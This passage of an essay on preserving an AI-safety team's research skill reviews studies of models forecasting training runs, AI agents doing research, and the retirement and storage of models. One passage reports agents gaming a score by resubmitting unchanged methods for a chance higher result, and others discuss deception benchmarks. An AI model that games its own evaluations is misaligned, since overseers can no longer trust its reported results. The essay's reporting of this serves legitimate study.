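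None of these models beat the simple forecast on reinforcement learning, and more training data could make them worse. The 9-billion-weight model without descriptions scored -0.08 when trained on 918 runs and -0.64 when trained on 8,727, probably because nearly all the added runs were pretraining. A later 2-billion-weight model, which trained for longer on a different selection of runs, scored 0.22 on the reinforcement-learning runs in a separate test panel. Models can therefore learn something about reward curves from logs, but they seem to need more suitable data.

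Scores like these can be too high if the training data includes close relatives of the test runs. One simple method finds the training runs that began most like the test run and copies how they continued. It scored 0.85 on loss curves when it could copy from the test run's own sweep, and 0.57 when it could not. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed whole sweeps from the training data, but some links remained. Two of the training sets contained 22 records connected to a test run, and removing them changed the small model's combined skill on pretraining and fine-tuning by at most 0.022. Under a looser definition, 462 of the original 918 training runs connect to some test run, although many of those links are only broad family names. The researchers had also seen test scores when they settled on the training recipe.

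A cleaner check used 129 runs by new owners that began after the researchers had fixed the models and prompts. The small model scored 0.72, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.74, so neither leaked test runs nor memorised results can explain all of their skill. But 85% of these runs had smooth pretraining curves, the easiest kind to predict. A conventional statistical method that was trained on the benchmark's training runs and used only the curve did slightly better than all three models, scoring 0.76.

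### Describing, implementing and anticipating

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a model may know a component of training, such as the rule for adjusting the weights. The model may be able to describe the component, implement it in code, or predict how it will affect a run. People usually ask language models for a description or an implementation, but a researcher deciding whether to test a change needs to predict its effect.

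The models can often recognise an effect that they fail to anticipate. In a matching test, they received two finished curves and two sets of settings from the same sweep and had to say which settings produced which curve. Five of the nine models were right 82% to 86% of the time, and three did no better than chance. But when Zhao and colleagues made the same match using forecasts that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced from the first 20% of a run, the results were also no better than chance. With four options instead of two, no model got more than 34% right. A model that can match settings to finished curves, but can't say beforehand which setting will do better, would be of limited help in planning experiments.

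The models did better on 72 small runs that the researchers trained themselves. Half the runs included a code change that froze the embeddings, the weights that represent individual words, from step 150 of 500. The models saw the curves for only the first 100 steps, before the change took effect. Given a description of the change, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed by it. Choosing the run that was ahead at step 100 was right for 46% of the pairs.

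Freezing the embeddings always made the result worse, so a forecaster that assumed any described change was harmful would also have got all 36 right. The researchers therefore trained another 72 runs, in which the change made the result worse in 18 pairs and better in the other 18. GPT-5.6 Sol again got all 36 right, and Claude Opus 5 got 35. Without the descriptions, both were close to chance.

The models clearly used what the description said about the change, but the test covered only one mechanism with a large effect in one small model. None of the eight changes the researchers first tried improved the result by enough, so for the helpful change they unfroze embeddings that they had frozen earlier. Someone with a basic knowledge of training could predict that preventing part of a model from learning will usually hurt it. On a subtler setting, how long to spend lowering the learning rate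 at the end of training, Claude Opus 5 was right on 73% of 33 pairs and GPT-5.6 Sol on 45%.

The model's predictions also depended on how the researchers asked. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to forecast each run separately from its training script, without a description, it predicted that freezing the embeddings would slightly improve the result. But when they asked it to compare two runs directly from the same scripts, it chose correctly every time. Successors who consulted an archived model in only one way might conclude that it lacked knowledge that a different question would have revealed.

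### From forecasts to choices

A forecast is useful if it helps a researcher choose which runs to continue. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten old pretraining sweeps and, at the 20% mark, kept only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. On average, that run finished very close to the best in its sweep. Keeping the runs that were leading at that point worked equally well only if several were continued, so using the model's forecasts instead would have saved 33.5% of the training budget in one group of sweeps and 42.6% in the other.

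Those savings are after-the-fact estimates from a few sweeps. On six of the sweeps, Claude Opus 5 had a higher skill score than GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.80 against 0.75, but chose much worse runs. Its choices missed the best result by an average of 19% of the sweep's range, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster can predict every run's result closely and still rank the top two in the wrong order. On fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sweeps, the forecasts did not improve on the rule of keeping the leaders, and no forecaster beat that rule in any group of sweeps by more than chance might explain.

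The method also had mixed results in predicting AI agents' progress through research tasks. The models forecast an agent's final score no better than repeating its best score so far would. But when the models saw several agents' attempts at each task together, they could rank the tasks fairly well by how much improvement remained.

### Predicting results before anyone runs the experiment

Deciding which experiment to run requires predicting its outcome before it has produced any results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model reads about two competing ideas for the same research goal and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a system that found relevant papers for them.

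Leakage is a particular problem in these tests because a published idea and its result usually appear in the same paper. A model trained on that paper may reproduce the result instead of predicting it. The researchers therefore also tested their own system on new, unpublished projects.

Special training seems to help with this task, as it did with loss curves. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models equalled or beat frontier models at comparing ideas. The training data covered only language processing and matched claims in papers with public leaderboards, which may contain errors. The experiments did not show how much the predictions would help someone choose ideas in practice.

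Few studies compare models' predictions with those of human experts. In the neuroscience study described earlier, models predicted results better than specialists did, but TEA LEAVES includes no human forecasters. A skill of 0.66 could be better or worse than an experienced researcher would achieve with the same information. She might do no better than the model with the curve alone, and her advantage might come from knowing what else to look at.

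### Training a model in scientific taste

Predicting which idea will score higher is a narrower skill than knowing which idea is worth pursuing. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and describes training a model in it by reinforcement learning from the research community's response. The trained model's ideas received higher ratings for potential impact than the comparison models' ideas. But those ratings are predictions, and it will take years to find out whether the ideas have any impact.

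*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) trained models on records of what each field had published and how prestigious the journal was. According to the paper, other work instead used the number of citations that accepted papers received. Frontier models that had not been trained on the publication records were close to chance at judging papers. They predicted favourable outcomes too often and put too many papers in the middle categories. The study proposes that a model could learn a field's judgement from these records without anyone first writing the criteria down.

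That is close to a claim about collective tacit knowledge. Publication records contain thousands of a research community's judgments, and a model may well find patterns in them that no editor could put into words. But the records leave out the arguments behind those judgments, and citations also reflect fashion and authors' reputations.

Citations would be a particularly poor guide for a field that had dispersed because people lost interest. If alignment came to look easy and researchers moved elsewhere, they would stop citing work on deception. A model trained on citations from those years might conclude that the old team's questions were unimportant, just when the team's successors needed to know why it had thought they mattered.

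### Absorbed from practitioners or worked out from data

Zhao and colleagues say that TEA LEAVES measures how much of practitioners' tacit knowledge models have acquired. A high score alone does not show that the knowledge came from practitioners, because a model could find the same regularities in the data on its own. The distinction matters mainly to someone who wants to preserve a particular group's skill, as it does with reinvention by trial and error.

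Much of the skill at predicting loss curves was probably learned from data, or at least could have been. LC-PFN scored nearly as well as the best language models after training on artificial curves, and the small Qwen model caught up with them by learning from numbers and settings. Neither needed a practitioner's description of a promising curve. A network that could not read text also did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol when both had the settings and complete curves of the three related runs (0.82 against 0.80).

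Predicting the effect of a code change from its description is different, because it requires knowledge that the visible curves didn't contain. The models presumably got that knowledge from what people had written about training, and perhaps from published code and logs. But any of it that somebody had written down was already explicit before the models learned it. The models did worse on reward curves and failures, which Zhao and colleagues also think researchers write up least. We would expect this if models had absorbed the written part of practitioners' knowledge and little of the rest, although these curves are also noisier and harder for anyone to predict.

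Comparing a model's mistakes with practitioners' mistakes might help to separate the two explanations. A model that had absorbed practitioners' judgement should be more likely to share some of their errors, such as giving up too early on runs with an unfamiliar shape, than one that had learned only from results. Testing this requires forecasts from people, but the public logs don't include those or the reasons for starting the runs.

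With little effort, the deception team could have typed a one-line prediction and a reason before each run. Its successors would then have up to 5,000 examples of what the team expected, and could see which results surprised it. They could also check whether a model made the same predictions as the team or only predicted the results correctly.

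## How models perform on whole research projects

Predicting how a run will end is a small part of a research project. If a model could carry out the whole project, the deception team's successors could ask it to do the work instead of learning the old team's skill. They would still have to choose a question and decide whether to believe the answer. AI agents can now do much of the work in between, but they have done badly at judging for themselves which approach deserved more time or when the evidence was good enough.

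### Six days on an unpublished question

Most tests of AI research either use tasks that a program can score or send AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. Conference review is a noisy measure. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used another method, called a shadow evaluation. The team gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the people who wrote that paper to review the agent's work as if for a conference. The agent could not have memorised the paper's findings or looked them up.

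They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure, combine and control by changing its weights. The other was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when TabPFN's accuracy dropped on new data, without access to the correct answers for that data.

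Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credit for running experiments. They could also have a second copy of the model and outside AI tools review their drafts.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the original deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no help with the research itself. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

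The authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1.

### Why the authors rejected the papers

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected most to its main conclusion, that no signal from inside TabPFN would help. The agent concluded this after trying a few such signals without success, which Nguyen called "proof by example". The agent recommended a simpler alarm that used only TabPFN's predictions, but Nguyen thought this was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another. The alarm was also much worse at telling harmful changes in the data from harmless ones when the changes were real, scoring 0.60, compared with 0.76 on artificial changes, where 0.5 is chance.

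Nguyen added that he already knew from experience that those internal signals don't work, and that the paper confirmed it. The agent had therefore recovered something an expert had learned by trial and error, much as PaperRepro recovers settings that a paper leaves out, but the agent then misjudged how much its results proved.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre". The agent had studied five apparently hand-picked traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and its results did not hold up when it added five more. Its main measure counted words typical of each trait. But the agent had trained the model on text typical of that trait, so a higher count might show only that the model had picked up some vocabulary.

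The training sets were also small, which Africa thought largely explained why the agent never produced the harmful behaviours it set out to study. He noted that these behaviours are "finicky to elicit by default", something a newcomer might learn from a colleague in the first week.

Both authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents misjudged how long to pursue them. The alarm agent dropped all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, based on weak tests, and never fundamentally changed direction again. The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring, but settled on the first of three methods after five hours because it had given some positive results. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

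Better criticism would probably not have been enough, because the AI reviews had already identified many of the same faults. The alarm agent's reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not mean that others would fail. But the reviews mixed the fatal problems with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again.

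The AI reviewer also seems to have undervalued the result that interested Africa most. The personality agent had found that a model could adopt the style of misaligned answers without becoming misaligned more broadly. Africa thought this was significant because earlier work suggested the opposite. The AI reviewer called what appears to be the same result "close to definitional", and someone who didn't know what the field expected could easily agree with it.

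Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail. Even an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both times in one case out of four. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. In a side comment, Africa complained that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, which is not necessarily a fault in the agent's paper. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. There was no comparison with a human researcher attempting either question in six days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

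Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and report many of the same problems. This agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly before it began testing a solution at scale. The rerun makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused the failures. It provides little evidence about later models, which they plan to test.

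### Ten alignment failures that benchmarks can score

Agents running on the same Claude model did much better when they had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. These included deception, which they defined as stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false, and sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

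Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score, then repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score for each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

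(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.27. If a model does not improve on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, however well it does on the others. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

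For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on larger models, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke it. The agents had therefore done more than learn to pass particular tests. But when they worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so much of the success seems to have depended on people choosing several good benchmarks that measured the same failure in different ways.

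For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher might have fixed such a problem after one trial run. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of their lead is probably luck. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas. They see the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks,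 agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

Chen and colleagues also ran agents 30 times with a human idea as the starting point and 30 times without one, and the two groups did about equally well. Every run began with a review of the published literature, so this does not show that agents can do without human knowledge. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% followed one approach, which built on a 2023 paper. When the researchers removed the literature review in a single run on sycophancy, the agents' score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents may not need a researcher's suggestions if they can read published research, but that research is explicit knowledge.

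The people who built the deception benchmarks had already decided when a misleading answer counts as deception, so the agents could begin work at once. Chen and colleagues say that people must keep adapting benchmarks as models improve, and that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new to have a benchmark.

The score also needs protection against cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

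### What OpenAI reports about its own researchers

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

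These figures are self-reported. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

The announcement also contains some evidence about practical know-how. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI's staff say agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems, which presumably have little written about them publicly. If so, agents are already supplying some of the local knowledge that people used to get from colleagues. But they may have found much of it in the company's code and documents, in which case that part wasn't tacit.

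OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates that agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian news report on the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a rate of 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. That rate is worrying for safety research, since these environments include tests for deception.

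OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not be entirely due to better models. The breakdown also suggests that agents do not always do well when success is easy to check. They did badly at writing code for running a model, even though it is usually possible to test whether such code works. They may struggle with large and unfamiliar systems as well as with judgement.

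According to the Russian report, OpenAI researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with an agent. Staff still thought they were better than agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, but one was not at all sure this would last. People may give themselves too much credit, so this is weaker evidence than a blind comparison.

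### A community of agents

A larger experiment included a blind comparison with human papers, although the judges were AI models. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that 936 agents produced 936 computational studies over twelve weeks on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and experiments. The judges rated the agents' papers higher than recent human papers for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, but lower for novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

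The high ratings for rigour are weak evidence that the papers are correct, because the AI judges read them without running the code. A Vietnamese news report, Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*, says that checking important criticisms against the code and data overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Those papers had already attracted serious criticism, so the rate for all 936 is probably lower. The experiment's own report has not yet been peer reviewed.

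### What successors would have to supply

Together, these results suggest that agents do best when somebody else has set the goal and the measure of success. The evidence is not conclusive, since the open-ended projects were also longer and gave the agents less frequent feedback. But the explanation fits the mistakes that Nguyen and Africa described, which were mostly about what to try, when to give up and how much a result had proved.

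Agents could therefore help the deception team's successors with some of the old team's work. If the successors had several good benchmarks for deception, agents could probably find training methods that improved a new model's scores. The successors would still have to judge whether the benchmarks suited that model.

Open-ended work would be riskier than the shadow evaluations, in which the original authors supplied the question and judged the results. A team about to disperse can write down the questions it would have tackled next, but it can't review papers that nobody has written yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Suppose an agent tried six ways to detect deception, found nothing and wrote a careful paper concluding that no test would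 work. Nguyen would have objected at once, but newcomers might abandon the approach unless they had some other way to judge the work.

AI reviewers might give some warning that a paper is bad. In the main shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so these evaluations don't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents also had none of the original authors' chats, logs or abandoned drafts. Their failures show what a general model with access to published work lacked, and a model with a team's records might do better. A team could test this before it disperses by giving the same unpublished question to two agents, only one of which could use the team's records of earlier projects. The team would review both papers without knowing which agent had written which. If the agent with the records chose better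 experiments, or kept working on a promising idea after a weak first result, that would be some evidence that the records contained the team's judgement as well as its results.

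## Keeping a skilled model and its records usable for years

Even if a model had learned the deception team's judgement, the team's successors would still have to be able to run it ten years later, and commercial models don't stay available for nearly that long. Going by the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the models the company retired in 2026 had been available for about 12 to 26 months.

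Some of the experiments described earlier will soon be harder to repeat because the models they used are being withdrawn. Claude Opus 4.5, which PaperRepro used in its main experiments, is due to retire on 22 January 2027. GPT-4o mini, which played every employee in the simulated companies, is due to leave OpenAI's API (the interface that lets other people's programs use its models) on 14 January, according to *OpenAI API models* on the independent tracker endoflife.date.

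### What has to survive besides the weights

To use the model's weights, the successors also need the code that specifies how to combine these numbers. They need the tokenizer too, which is the table used to convert text into the numbered pieces the model works with. With the wrong tokenizer, the model would receive gibberish.

These files are small and easy to copy. The software that runs them is harder to keep because it depends on other software, including the drivers for a particular make of chip. The team could store most of this software in a container, which packages a program with the other programs it needs, but the successors would still need a chip that could run it. As a last resort, programmers could rewrite the calculation for new hardware, since it is mostly multiplication and addition. Small differences in rounding would then change some of the model's answers.

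A model also learns to work with particular tools. In February 2026, OpenAI retired the coding model codex-mini-latest, along with an older command-running tool that only this model could use. Anyone who restored the model would have to rebuild the tool or test how well the model worked with a different one.

A model's instructions and tests can disappear even if the model is kept. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announce a plan to retire custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, and move them to another format. OpenAI has also scheduled its platform for storing and running model tests to close on 30 November 2026. If the deception team had kept its conventions and tests only in these products, its successors might have the right model but not know what to ask it.

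An old experiment may not run even if its model is still available. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary when someone repeats a question. Researchers often set it to zero to make results easier to reproduce, and a script that did so would need an older version of the API or a change to the experiment.

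Finally, the successors need permission to use what survives. The team's chats may contain private remarks, unpublished work and instructions for making models deceive people. Once the team has disbanded, it may be unclear who can agree to a new use, so the members would need to settle this before they leave. Account settings can also block access. In ChatGPT, someone who uploads a file to another person's shared folder and later loses access to the folder can no longer open the file, even though it stays there.

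### The cost of storing a model and of running it

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. It has about 1.05 trillion of them. At two bytes each, they take up

1.05 × 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2.1 × 10¹² bytes,

or 2.1 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A team could keep three copies in different places for very little money.

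Running the model costs far more. To answer at a reasonable speed, it needs its weights in the memory of the chips that do the calculation. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 2,100 gigabytes of weights alone would fill 26.25 chips. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the team would need four servers, or 32 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that is about $1,500 a day or $560,000 a year. Rounding each weight to half a byte would reduce this to seven chips, but such heavy rounding can change a model's answers. Without the old team, it would be hard to tell whether the model's judgement had suffered.

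But the successors would not need the model all year, and a week at the same price would cost about $11,000. Readers of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* on the forum LessWrong debated a similar point after one suggested restarting old models from time to time. One replied that this would have most of the costs of running them continuously. Another replied that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly run would need very little computing unless the software proved difficult to reinstall. The arithmetic supports the second reply on the cost of chips.

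The software is the greater uncertainty. Nobody seems to have published a test of restoring a large commercial model after years in storage. People still run GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released openly in 2019, but it is small and programmers have kept the software around it up to date. A model that nobody has touched for ten years would be harder to restore. The deception team could learn something about the difficulty by asking an outsider to install its model on a clean machine once a year, while somebody is still available to explain any failures.

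### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. Anthropic made it partly because retiring models restricts research on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs", but added that Anthropic still needed practical ways to preserve access.

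The commitment keeps open the possibility of bringing a model back, but it gives nobody outside the company a right to use that model, which is the main gap for someone who wants to store research skill. It also doesn't mention versions that customers have fine-tuned, or the software and tools a model needs. An experimental model that one small team trained on its own transcripts might not count as being in significant internal use.

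According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it and researchers found it interesting, and it has not committed to doing the same for every model. A model with a rare research skill but few users would have a weaker case for being kept available. Opus 3 never went out of service, so its continued use doesn't test whether a stored model can be restarted.

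Anthropic also interviews models when it retires them, and keeps the transcripts. The interviews cover a model's development and use, and its preferences about future models. An interview meant to preserve research skill would need to cover particular cases instead. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. The deception team's assistant could judge all 5,000 logged runs in that time, at about 83 a day. The successors could read those judgements without running the model. If they restored it, they could ask about the same runs again and see whether its answers had changed.

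OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring most generally available models from its API, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model is retired. But a model can leave ChatGPT sooner. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that GPT-5.5 would leave those products on 14 October 2026, less than six months after its release in April. By early December, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* did not list it. The API was unaffected, and endoflife.date still showed GPT-5.5 as active there in late November. A researcher who relied on GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT could therefore probably still use it through the API, but without the memory and saved instructions that ChatGPT added to each conversation.

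Users can sometimes delay a model's retirement. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it because some paying users wanted more time to adapt. OpenAI (2026) later announced in January that it would retire the model on 13 February. If a research community has dispersed, few users remain to complain about a retirement.

Fine-tuned models are especially vulnerable to being retired. A customer's fine-tuned OpenAI model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot start new training jobs. A team that had trained its skill into such a model would eventually lose the model and could not simply repeat the training on a newer OpenAI model.

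With an open-weight model, the team could store its fine-tuned version with the software that runs it, and no company could switch off that copy. The team would still have to obey the licence and do all the maintenance itself, and it might have to accept a less capable model than the best commercial ones.

### How skill can fade between versions

The successors might prefer a newer model to the old team's assistant, since the newer model would probably be better at most things. But it would not automatically have the old team's skill, and further training can damage that skill even in the same model.

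Fine-tuning changes the weights that older skills depend on, but the training error is measured only on the new examples. In a toy model with one weight, *w*, suppose the error is (*w* − 1)² on an old task and (*w* − 3)² on a new one. Once the model has learned the old task perfectly, *w* is 1. Training on the new task alone then moves *w* to 3, which raises the error on the old task from 0 to 4. Training on both tasks equally moves *w* to 2, with an error of 1 on each.

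A real model has billions of weights, so there are often settings that suit both tasks. Training is much more likely to find them if the data still includes examples of the old task, so developers mix old examples with new ones to reduce forgetting. The deception team's successors could do this only if they had the team's records, or at least some of its model's old answers.

A new model may also be trained on a different mix of data and never acquire the skill. TEA LEAVES reports a related effect in a forecasting model that did worse on reinforcement learning after thousands of runs, nearly all from pretraining, were added to its training data. The model had no useful skill at reinforcement learning to lose, since the smaller training set had not produced one. But the result does show that a large amount of data about one kind of judgement can make a model worse at another.

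Developers might not notice if a new model lost some of the old one's research judgement. A new assistant could score higher than the old one on every public benchmark and still be worse at noticing when a model knows it is being tested, because no public benchmark measures that skill. Nobody knows how much research judgement carries over from one commercial model to the next.

Another option is distillation, which trains the new model on the old one's answers. This is imitation learning with the old model as the expert, so the new model copies only what the old one's answers show. If every question is about when to stop a run, the new model gets no examples of how the old one would have planned a project. It also copies the old model's mistakes.

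The mistakes can accumulate if each generation learns from the one before. Suppose a first model agrees with the team on 90% of decisions to stop or continue a run, and a second model agrees with the first 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the second model agrees with the team when both models are right or when their two mistakes cancel out:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If every model agrees with its predecessor at a rate *a*, the *n*th model agrees with the team at a rate of

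(1 + (2*a* − 1)ⁿ) / 2.

For *a* = 0.9, this falls to 76% for the third model and 66% for the fifth. A value of 50% would mean that no connection with the team's decisions remained. If models continue to be retired at the present rate, a team should expect at least about five generations in ten years.

Real mistakes are not independent, which can make the result better or worse. A new model trained on many answers may average out the old one's random errors. But if the first model had learned to predict stops from the short names one researcher gave her runs, each later model could inherit that shortcut unchanged. Training every generation on the original records would avoid passing errors from model to model, though a model could still learn the same shortcut from the records themselves.

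Skill that a model has written down should be easier to transfer to another model, since PaperRepro's notes also helped models that had not written them. A team could keep such notes when it changes models, but it would lose any skill the first model could not describe.

### The weights, the archive and a group that uses both

The price of storage is not a good reason to keep only the model or only the original records, because the records need not take up more space than a large model. The simulated companies' 45 million words would fit in less than a gigabyte. Sandia's 1,500 hours of interviews would take about 1.5 terabytes at an assumed gigabyte per hour, somewhat less than the weights of Mistral Large 4.

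An archive also depends less on old software. Systems like AquiLLM search by meaning, using a separate model that turns each passage into a list of numbers. If that model is no longer available, the stored numbers can't be compared with new questions, but the team's successors can use the original text to build a new index. They couldn't recover that text from the old index, or the team's transcripts from the weights of a model trained on them.

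That makes it risky to keep summaries and delete the originals. OpenAI's Meetings plugin, for example, takes notes on a conversation and then deletes the audio. The notes might record that the group decided to drop a test, but a later model could not check the recording to learn that two people had objected, or that everyone had laughed at the result before anyone explained what was wrong with it.

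The weights and the archive cannot adapt to new circumstances on their own, but a small group that kept using both could adapt them. Its members might rerun one old test on each important new model, notice when a tool had stopped working, and correct the assistant when it misread the team's shorthand. They would also add new records, so that the archive did not end when the team disbanded. The survey of expert systems from the 1980s suggests that such upkeep matters, since companies abandoned many working programs after losing the people who developed and maintained them.

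The group would need funding, which would be an obvious thing to cut once funders thought the problem was solved. The group might also change the skill over time. Three people who spent ten years running the same few tests could become very good at them and forget why the original team had considered others. Even so, paying two or three people to work part-time might preserve more than spending much more on storage, because they would discover what was missing while they could still ask some of the original team.

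### Whether the archive is worth more than the model

If the deception team could protect only one store for its successors, there is a good case for choosing the archive over the model's weights. A model trained in 2026 has learned only what 2026 methods could extract from the records. A later model might make better use of the same screen recordings, or connect a remark in one meeting with a run that failed eight months later. The successors could also check the new model's claims against the records, which they could not do with the old weights alone. The benchmark researchers improved forecasting most by showing a model similar past runs, which is possible only if someone has kept those runs.

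This argument holds only if the records contain the skill and the difficulty is extracting it. No model can recover a distinction that left no trace. If a sparse log doesn't show whether a run crashed or a researcher gave up on it, a better model can only make a better guess. Improved models therefore add most to an archive that already includes reasons, disagreements and failed attempts.

The old model may also have learned from material that the archive lacks, such as thousands of practice attempts that nobody saved, or corrections in conversations that the team later deleted for privacy. It would also have been trained on the writing of the team's own time, whereas a model from 2036 might interpret "deception" in an old transcript in a sense that the word acquired only in 2033. If the successors were restarting the field in a hurry, it would also help that they could question the old model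 as soon as it ran, whereas training a new one on the archive would take time and people who could judge the result.

The best argument against relying on the archive is specific to AI research, where the models are also the things under study. Later researchers can use a logged score of 0.3 to check their setup only if they can still run the model that produced it. If they rerun it and get 0.05, they probably set something up differently, and can look for the mistake before trusting a reassuring result on a new model. An astronomer who inherits a telescope doesn't have this problem, because she can test it on a star her predecessors measured.

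This is a reason to keep the weights of the models the team tested, which may differ from the model it used as an assistant. A later model could replace the assistant if it were better, but it could not replace a model whose behaviour the team had already measured. The archive still looks like the better choice for answering questions about what the team thought and why, provided that its records include reasons. To reproduce the team's experiments, its successors would also need the tested models, and if those were closed commercial models, only their developers could make them available.

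## Passing a model's skill on to people

An archived model that still ran could do some of the deception team's old work for its successors. The successors would still need some of the skill themselves, because agents have often misjudged how much their own results prove, and someone has to know enough to overrule them.

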